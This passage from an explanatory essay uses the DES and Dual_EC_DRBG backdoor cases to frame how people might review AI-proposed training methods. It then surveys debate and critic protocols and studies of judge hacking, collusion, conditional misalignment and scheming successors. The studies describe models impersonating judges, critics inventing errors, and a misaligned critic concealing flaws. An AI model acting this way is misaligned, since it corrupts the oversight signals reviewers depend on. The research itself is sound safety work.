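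About 15 years later, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small differences between messages pass through a cipher. It broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. When Biham and Shamir replaced DES's tables with random ones, the cipher became far weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that the team had known of the attack in 1974 and chosen the tables to withstand it. The team kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack.

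The suspicious tables had made DES stronger. Its most serious weakness was its publicly known key length of 56 bits, which critics had called too short from the beginning. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys.

### The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption also needs random numbers that nobody else can predict. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them, so a point can also be multiplied by a whole number. The standard listed the coordinates of both points but did not show how Q was chosen.

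In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of sQ, then uses a coordinate of sP as its next secret. Someone who sees the output should not be able to work out sP. But suppose the designer picked the points so that P = dQ, where only the designer knows d. Then

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

The designer can take one block of output, try all 65,536 possibilities for its 16 missing bits, multiply each resulting point by d, and check the results against the following output. This reveals the generator's next secret and all its later output.

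Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They could show that a back door was possible but not that anyone held the key to it, because no known method could calculate d from P and Q at that size. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had put a back door in the standard. NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

A reviewer could have checked every line of the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm without finding an incorrect step. The danger came entirely from how someone had chosen one constant, and the text did not describe that choice.

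### Asking where every choice came from

In both cases, a designer who knew more than the public supplied numbers without reasons, which made outsiders suspicious. The suspicion turned out to be wrong about the DES tables and well founded for Q. Outsiders could not have told the difference from the numbers alone, and for DES they took about 15 years to learn enough.

An obvious response is to require the author to show how it derived every free choice. Designers of later ciphers often take constants from familiar sources, such as the digits of π, to show that they didn't choose them for a hidden purpose. For a training method, the free choices include the mixture of data, the learning rate, the random seed, the numerical precision and the models used for the experiments. The counterfactual-rebuttal method, for example, sets β to 0.1. Ten such choices with four plausible options each allow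 more than a million combinations. An author who could try many of them might report the one that looked best by luck, even without meaning to deceive.

What reviewers should ask for depends on whether the choice is supposed to matter. Any random point would have worked as Q, so users could have removed the danger by generating their own. Replacing the DES tables with random ones would have badly weakened the cipher. If the author says that a setting is arbitrary, the reviewer can pick a new value after the method is submitted and see whether the results hold. If the author says that a particular value is necessary, the author should state the criterion so that the reviewer can check that the value meets it. IBM could have done this for DES only by publishing the attack. An AI might likewise have to teach its reviewers something new before they could understand its choices.

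Open derivation can still hide a planted flaw, because the author chooses the recipe. In *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2014), Bernstein and colleagues tried many combinations of natural-looking starting points and standard methods for generating elliptic-curve constants, and obtained a curve whose coefficient contained the string BADA55. A designer who knew of a rare secret weakness could have searched for a curve with that weakness instead, and published a derivation that looked innocent. Open derivation is a stronger safeguard if somebody else fixes the recipe before the author knows what it will produce.

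Training data is much harder to derive than a handful of constants. Claude Sonnet 5's best training set in Anthropic's study had roughly 2,400 examples, and the wording of each was a free choice, so nobody could justify every choice individually. The reviewer could instead ask for the procedure that produced the examples, have a different model run it with a new random seed, and train on the result. If the benefit disappears, it depended on something missing from the written procedure.

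## Using AI critics and debate to find the flaw

A reviewer who would not find a flaw alone may recognise it once a second model points it out. For example, a reviewer could easily miss that the counterfactual-rebuttal method never checks the first answers of the model it trains. If a second model objects that the method will also teach the trained model to defend its mistakes, the reviewer can confirm the objection in a minute by rereading how the agent built the data.

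A model that does this job is called a critic. There is some evidence that critics help, since models in the Tampered ML tests picked the sound design more often when they could also read critiques of both designs.

### One round with a critic

The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. An author model gives an answer and explains it.
2. A critic reads the answer and argues that it is wrong. In some versions it may also agree.
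3. A judge reads both and accepts or rejects the answer.

Longer versions let the author reply, or continue for several rounds.

During training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. If the judge accepts the answer in six of eight votes, the author gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The author should therefore learn to avoid flaws that a critic can expose. After training, developers keep only the author's first answer from each exchange. In the Google DeepMind post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the author's first answers end up correct.

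A lying critic is a much bigger problem at review time, because the reviewer has to act on its objections to one particular justification. A false objection might waste the reviewer's afternoon or lead them to reject a sound method.

### Prover–estimator debate

In an obfuscated argument, nobody knows where the flaw is, so a critic can't name the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate for this situation. One model, the prover, makes the argument, and another, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true.

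1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims that settle it by an agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. It does this for all of them jointly, so it can say, for instance, that exactly one is false.
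4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that subclaim.
5. When the claim is small enough for a person to judge, a human decides whether it is true.

In each round the prover receives

reward = weight × direction × (outcome − estimator's earlier probability),

and the estimator receives the negative of this. The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the outcome is the human verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random from the estimator's own probabilities and works out whether the main claim would be true. The prover therefore earns rewards by catching the estimator either contradicting itself or disagreeing with the human. It also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer.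 The weights grow from round to round, so an estimator that lies early and is caught late loses more than it gained.

Take the sycophancy cure that rests on eight claims, and suppose again that exactly one is false but nobody knows which. Under the older rules of debate, a critic would have to pick one and would be right one time in eight. The estimator can instead say that exactly one is false, which makes each claim 7/8 likely to be true and the conclusion certainly false. If the prover picks a claim and calls 7/8 too low, it gains 1/8 when the human finds the claim true and loses 7/8 when the human finds it false. On average it gets

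7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.

The prover can't profit from a flaw that it can't locate itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that an honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable in a sense explained below, can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions. Here d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures its sensitivity to errors. The second is that, for any prover, some estimator can hold its average payoff to about

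share of questions answered correctly × 1/ρ^(d+1).

A prover that is right 60% of the time therefore gets at most about 60% of what an honest prover can get, and it does best by being right.

These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about 17 million for eight. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

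### Honest arguments that the protocol rejects

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its subclaims can cause only limited errors in its conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. To overturn the conclusion, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. Making a random quarter of the favourable studies wrong is certain to change the conclusion, so ρ is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4, whether there are 60 studies or 6,000.

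Conjunctive arguments, which need every claim to be true, are much less stable. If one of eight claims is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has only a 1/8 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. So ρ is 8, and with 1,000 claims it would be 1,000. An estimator could declare a true conclusion false while being off by only 1/8 on each of the eight claims. An honest prover that exposed this would gain only 1/8, too little to make up for losing on the main question.

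The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even when they are honest and sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since it also keeps unstable dishonest arguments from winning.

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, commented on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), praising the technical work but doubting that it should much change anyone's view of the problem. Barnes saw the difficulty as telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, since nobody had doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples, and hoped for one that could also trust large, unstable arguments when the debaters have a quick way of knowing which branch to examine.

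Irving agreed, and said the team hoped for more experiments with people and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. It reports a proof that such arguments exist when the lowest-level claims have enough independent evidence, but the proof helps only if the evidence really is independent.

A later result shows that better debate rules alone won't remove this limit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. One player, the author, splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other player, the critic, then either shows that the split is too sensitive to errors, in which case the author loses, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. This repeats until one claim is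 left, which a human judges. The critic never has to know which subclaim is false. Honesty is the best strategy for both players on every individual question, whereas the earlier result held only on average.

If the main claim is false, each pass down the tree has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of ending at a false claim. Imagine a three-level argument in which every claim rests on a majority of 99 others, and the author says that two thirds of those are true. The bottom level has about 970,000 claims, but each pass has at least a 1 in 64 chance (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4) of exposing the author, so about 190 passes would do so with 95% probability. If instead every claim rests on eight others that must all be true, the bottom level has 512 claims and each pass has a 1 in 512 chance of finding a single flaw, so a reviewer might as well check them all.

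Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. They also argue that people should distrust any argument that depends on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. This advice is reasonable but would rule out many justifications for training methods. The argument for the sycophancy cure fails if any of its eight claims is wrong, and the claim that nothing relevant changes between the largest tested model and the successor can't be replaced by a majority vote. Other parts could be made to tolerate a wrong judgement, for example by claiming only that most of 20 independent experiments show the effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove the precise parts of an argument in Lean and debate the rest.

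The theory also assumes that the two models know similar things. In the same discussion, Irving said that a prover much stronger than the estimator, or very different from it, may be able to make arguments the estimator can't defend against. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that debate theory mostly treats an AI's advantage as computing power, though much of it may come from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned. An AI that has run thousands of training experiments would have this kind of advantage over its reviewers and over any critic that hadn't seen the results.

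### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built the prover–estimator protocol with small Llama models and trained it on questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to a stronger model's verdicts, and rewarded the prover for finding claims where the estimator was wrong and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

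Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and in a sample debate it gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though it had the passage in its prompt. The prover behaved much like the original model, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou call such outcomes "non-informative equilibria", where the players settle into behaviour that reveals nothing about the truth.

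They blame this failure on a mismatch between the rewards and what the models can learn from them, and do not consider it a refutation of the theory. They say that scale alone does not explain the failure, but they also list the models' small size among the likely causes, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Most of the experiment used a model with one billion parameters, and their largest model, with eight billion, took four days to train for 120 steps. The debates were also too shallow to contain obfuscated arguments, so nobody has yet tested whether the protocol handles those in practice.

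### Training against a critic

Simpler protocols have worked better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They compared three sources of reward and measured the accuracy of the author's answers on new problems:

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy |
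|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

The researchers consider what happened after the peak more important. With the judge alone, accuracy soon fell while the reward kept rising. This is judge hacking, or winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. The author learned to insert comments posing as the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained some kind of impersonation. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed high. Developers without correct answers to compare against wouldn't know when to stop training, so avoiding a collapse matters more to them than two extra points at the peak.

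In early runs without a length limit, the critic also hacked the judge by writing longer and longer attacks, and it won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit its visible text to between 50 and 150 words, though it could reason privately at any length. They consider judge hacking the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a short limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

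Even with the limit, by the end of training the critic quibbled over wording and rarely conceded. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it got more reward for attacking them. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words, the critic regularly invented quotations from the author's solution. Letting the author reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the ordinary judge with a critic.

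Another test is relevant to whether a judge can recognise a flaw that a critic points out. The researchers gave a critic the correct verdicts during training and rewarded it for convincing the judge of them. It learned to do this only slowly, although a critic trained just to classify solutions became accurate. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. So a critic can spot a flaw and still fail to convince the person or model that has to act on it.

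### Harsh, empty attacks

In a similar study from July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues cite as concurrent work, Wells and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B to play both author and critic on competition mathematics. The main judge was a much smaller Llama model. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke last. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts began to get much worse, mainly because it rejected correct solutions.

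The critic had learned to attack every solution in strong language, even correct ones. Sometimes it first said that a solution appeared correct, then condemned it in its final statement, when the author could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted for longer but showed the same trend. The researchers attribute this to the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word.

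The author's accuracy rose anyway. This is possible because training depends on which answers get more reward, even if the judge rejects most of them. Suppose the attacks cut the judge's approval of correct answers from 90% to 30%, and of wrong answers from 50% to 5%. Correct answers still get more reward, so the author still learns to give them. But a critic that helps in training this way can be of little use for reviewing a finished document, because a reviewer who relied on it would reject 70% of sound justifications.

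The results come from one training run per condition. Kenton and colleagues also think the problems were so easy for the Qwen model that the team had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics without training them. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, a judge saw the solution and the stronger model's defence of it, with no critic.

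Critics helped clearly in three of the five pairs of models, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairs. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. The pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

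*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update by the same researchers, adds mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect and recognising right solutions counts as much as recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Author and critic / judge | Solution only | With author's defence | With defence and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
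| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

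The researchers count the critic as a success in five of the eight rows, compared with the author's defence alone. But in all three mathematics rows, the defence had made the judge perform worse than when it read only the solution. For gpt-oss on mathematics, the critic only undid that damage. This matters for reviewing training methods because a justification is itself the author's defence of its proposal.

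The judges also depended heavily on their critics. On one set of problems, the strongest Qwen judge had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The problems the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains some of the difference. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that much of the benefit came from judges accepting a better classifier's verdicts without checking them, despite being instructed to check. If so, the judge adds little protection against a mistaken or dishonest critic. One commenter objected that the set-up sounded more like an elaborate grader than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

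*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate. The experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, did not improve accuracy. Weighted votes by several people reached 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.

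The improvement is encouraging because the researchers had chosen the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. But a single judge who had read a debate was still wrong more than four times in ten, while someone guessing between two statements would be wrong half the time. The questions were also about facts, and no judge had to find a flaw in an argument.

### How many rounds

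The evidence is mixed on whether letting the author reply protects against a bluffing critic. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, where a critic helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later exchanges in 94% to 99% of cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise found judges about as accurate when two advisers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments as when they could rebut them. Judges seem to have benefited more from hearing both sides than from the rebuttals.

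Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined what happens when the players compete harder. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each player made several attempts and submitted the one a weaker judge scored highest. Selecting attempts this way approximates training but leaves the model unchanged.

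On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone led the judge to rate them more favourably but made them less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the author reply to the critic improved accuracy further on programming and logic puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean. On those proofs, letting the author think for longer worked better than debate. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference.

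That last result appears to conflict with DeepMind's. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the author. But choosing the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the author can learn tricks it would almost never have produced at the start. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit from stronger critics.

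The researchers also weakened its critics by turning off the model's reasoning to save money, so the critics worked out their objections in the text the judge read. They often raised and withdrew several objections before finding the real error, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A reviewer would be better served by a critic that reasons first and submits only the objections it hasn't ruled out.

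### Using a critic on a training method

All of these experiments had known answers, so the researchers could tell when a critic was misleading the judge. A developer who trained an AI on verdicts about its justifications would not have known answers to check against. Critics that won almost every time would look suspicious, but a slow loss of accuracy like the one in Wells and colleagues' study could go unnoticed.

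The DeepMind judges also had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so an author could win with bad reasoning and a correct answer. A reviewer of a training method needs to judge the reasoning itself. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones on subjects without an objective answer.

People might be especially biased when judging whether a safety scheme will work. In the discussion of prover–estimator debate, Irving noted that many organisations plan to use such methods for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". A human judges the last round, so if people accept a certain kind of hopeful claim too easily, a prover can steer the debate toward such a claim and beat an estimator that accurately gives it a low probability.

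A critic may also miss the same things as the author. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the critic was a copy of the author, and the judge came from the same model family. If all three believe that models flatter users because they want approval, none is likely to question that claim in a justification. A critic from another developer might raise different objections, though models trained on the same research papers could still share the belief. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether a critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on the critic. For training methods, reviewers could do this by planting flaws, but this would test the critic only on flaws that people know how to plant.

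Debate offers no protection if the two models cooperate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton state that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying as hard as they can to win, and that models which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues instructed an author model to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction. When they told the critic to mislead as well, the author model's accuracy still rose, but the critic kept inventing errors and the weakened judge accepted them. However, neither model had a goal of its own, and the rewards still made them compete. A model whose goal was for a flawed method to succeed could recognise the flaw as critic and not report it, perhaps raising a few minor objections to look thorough.

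Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore suggest starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude, and then sometimes running full debates on finished work. Reviewers could also plant a flaw in the justification before the critic reads it. This would expose a critic that reports no flaws at all, but a critic that can tell the planted flaw from the author's could report only the planted one.

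## Testing the claimed mechanism by experiment

If an AI author, its critic and the reviewer all wrongly believe that models flatter users to win approval, they won't find the mistake by arguing with one another. An experiment can reveal it, provided that this explanation and the competing explanations predict different results.

### Predictions that rivals don't share

The invented cure for sycophancy rests on the claim that models agree because they seek approval, and that the training takes away this pull. At least two other accounts fit the AI's evidence equally well. In an example that Irpan and colleagues give from their data, the user's opinion is the opening sentence: "I like answer A, but what do you think?" A model trained on such prompts may simply have learned to ignore opening sentences. Or it may have become stubborn and now resist every correction. The three accounts make these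 predictions about the trained model:

| Test | The wish to please is gone | It ignores opening sentences | It is stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opinion in the opening sentence | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Wrong opinion at the end of the prompt | Resists | Gives in | Resists |
| Opening sentence holds a fact the question depends on | Uses it | Misses it | Uses it |
| Textbook corrects a wrong answer at the end of the prompt | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

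The AI's own evidence is the first row, where the expected result is the same under all three accounts, so it can't favour any of them. How strongly a result favours one account over another depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model that has lost the wish to please would pass the second test 90% of the time, and one that ignores opening sentences would pass 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of the first account against the second by 4.5. On the first test the ratio is about 1, however many questions the AI asks.

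The second test is realistic because the position of the hint affected the results of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, roughly as the account about opening sentences predicts.

The author should write down the prediction before running the test, because a defender of the approval account can fit it to almost any result afterwards. If a model still agrees when no user is watching, the defender can say that training for approval left a habit that persists without a user. That may be true, but it is a different claim, with different predictions about the successor. Anthropic's agents had to freeze their mini-papers before training, but that didn't guarantee useful predictions. The counterfactual-rebuttal paper predicts only that the effect will carry over to new questions under pressure, and a stubborn model would show that too.

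Some authors name a rival to the mechanism they claim. A human researcher's plan for reducing deception, which Chen and colleagues reprint, adds training examples to keep the model from "learning to detect pressure clauses rather than to hold its belief". In about a quarter of the plan's pressured examples, the pressure pushes the model toward the truth. These are sensible precautions, but a reviewer would need to compare training runs with and without them to know whether they worked.

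### Removing the cause and supplying it another way

In their private-grader test, Shapira and colleagues removed the chance to please the user, which was the supposed cause. The user's false belief still influenced the models about as much as before. This null result would mean little if the models had ignored the instruction, so the researchers separately checked that the models understood it and used it when it mattered.

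They also tested the supposed cause, pleasing the user, against a rival one, following the more trustworthy source. In some prompts, the user gave one wrong answer and an outside source gave another. If pleasing the user were the cause, models should side with the user. When models changed their answer, they more often sided with the source that looked more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. The user still mattered a little, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

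An intervention can mislead if it changes two things at once. Deleting the user's opinion removes both a person to please and a claim about the answer, so either change could explain a drop in agreement. An experiment can separate the two explanations by keeping the claim and changing only who makes it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a similar flaw in its own experiment. Switching a hint from one answer to another also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so the design could not separate the effects.

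### Changing the setting

A model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The stronger AI might claim that dilution prevents the wider misbehaviour. But the model might instead learn to misbehave only on prompts that resemble the bad examples. In either case, we would expect good results on ordinary test questions.

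In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on which the accounts differ. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% on the same questions when it was also instructed to format its answers as Python strings, as in the code examples. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code left a similar weakness. The researchers say diluting the insecure code with harmless data can still be worthwhile because it also lowers the rate when such cues are present, but it leaves some misalignment that ordinary questions rarely reveal.

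Inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its production models, shows how an explanation can pass one test and still be incomplete. Developers add a line to the training prompts that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested whether the line's meaning matters and found that lines describing the behaviour protected the model, while an irrelevant line did not. But Dubiński and colleagues found that later prompts of similar form could bring the misbehaviour back, even when their meaning was the opposite of the original line's. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word and found that negating the prompt or using English synonyms often still triggered misbehaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. So the line's meaning helps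 determine whether the training works, but it is a poor predictor of when the protection will fail.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can test a claim about what training changed more directly than behaviour can. One plausible claim was that DPO, the preference training in the counterfactual-rebuttal method, makes models less toxic by reducing the activity of a few "toxic neurons". *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this by taking four models that had not yet been through DPO and setting only those neurons to the activity they had after it. If the claim were right, this should have produced most of the improvement. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons produced only 2.5% to 24% of it, depending on the model, so the claim was mostly wrong.

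Yang and colleagues' own explanation is that DPO reduces toxicity through small shifts across all the neurons in the layers they studied. They sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, and changing all four groups at once reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because the groups contain more than half the neurons and leave out those whose shifts increased toxicity. In a better test, they produced the supposed cause without DPO by adjusting the original models' neurons according to each neuron's orientation toward toxicity. Toxicity fell at least as much as under DPO at suitable settings, though a measure of language quality also dropped.

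Two training methods can get the same score by changing different things. Irpan and colleagues trained models to ignore the user's opinion, either by training their answers or by training their internal activity. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally. But in the model they examined, training the answers moved the internal activity for prompts with and without an opinion further apart, and training the activity barely improved the measure that answer training optimises. They also used both methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.7% of the time after answer training and 38.1% after activity training. A reviewer who saw only the sycophancy scores would have had no reason to expect that difference.

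Evidence from inside the model also has to distinguish between rival explanations. Irpan and colleagues recorded a small model's activity on a question without the user's opinion and copied it into a run with the opinion. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time instead of 49%. The human plan for reducing deception cites this as the most direct published evidence that the model knows the truth and pressure suppresses it. But the researchers replaced the activity at every layer and every position in the prompt, which comes close to deleting the opinion, and almost any account of sycophancy predicts that deleting the opinion would help. Replacing the activity at one layer raised the figure only to 65%.

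Shapira and colleagues designed a more discriminating test. In two small open models with billions of weights, they set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers, while protecting those important for ordinary questions. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and general ability barely changed. The models also became less willing to accept correct answers from experts, textbooks and tools, although the researchers had not used such examples to choose the weights. One would expect this if the cause of sycophancy is a general tendency to believe what the prompt says.

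When the researchers chose weights using claims from reliable sources instead, only about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. They also found no consistent sign that excessive praise for a user's work shares this mechanism. A fix for factual agreement may therefore leave other kinds of flattery unchanged, contrary to the invented AI's promise of truth "in every setting".

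Researchers can read too much into internal measurements. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activity, can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Comparing a model before and after training can also produce false discoveries, because an old feature may look new if the model now represents it differently. Adding a feature to the model's activity and watching how its behaviour changes gives better evidence that the feature causes the behaviour, but the addition may affect behaviour through an unintended route. Internal measurements can still reveal side effects that a justification leaves out. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that training disturbed features for code even when the task was unrelated to programming.

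### Judging what a result means

Even a correct experiment may provide little evidence about whether a successor is safe, because its result is a proxy and someone has to judge how well it applies to the successor. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning a task that has no clear criteria for success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. For example, a reviewer may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving small model is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions doesn't necessarily remove such judgements, because some of the smaller questions may require them too.

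They give five reasons why errors in AI-made research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training an AI to get reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. AI mistakes may also not resemble human ones. For example, an agent that writes an experiment could leave traces of its authorship that show the model under test that it is in an experiment, and a person wouldn't think to check for them. Agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes. They can also produce more research than people have time to check carefully. A solution for a very capable AI may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

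Bowkis and colleagues argue for these differences but don't measure them. Some already have support. For example, different models independently took false mathematical shortcuts in Schmitt and colleagues' study. The problem would get worse if agents also designed the safety measures, because a flaw in one measure would affect all the later research that relied on it.

### Ten papers with one premise

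Many experiments that agree may still be weak evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how agents behave, such as the persona selection model, an account of why AI assistants might act like people. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong, even though each experiment was done correctly.

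Suppose the reviewer starts with a one-in-five chance that the successor is scheming. An honest successor passes every paper's test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming successor passes all ten once in 1,024 tries. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is

0.2 × (1/1,024) / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1/1,024)),

or about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose the tests work only if a shared premise is true, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, a scheming successor passes every test. Its chance of passing all ten is therefore 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 10.1%, and the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 1 in 41. The reviewer who treated the papers as independent underestimated the chance of scheming by a factor of about 100.

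Ten more papers that rely on the same premise would leave the figure at about 1 in 41. An experiment that cut the doubt about the premise from 10% to 1% would bring it to about 1 in 370. So the reviewer should check what the papers have in common before asking for more.

It can be difficult to tell whether the results are independent. Bowkis and colleagues note that reviewers' shared biases also connect the results, and that papers can depend on one another as a group even when no two do. For example, given two fair coin tosses and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. A reviewer could rely on a few key papers chosen by an agent, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

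### From a weaker model to its successor

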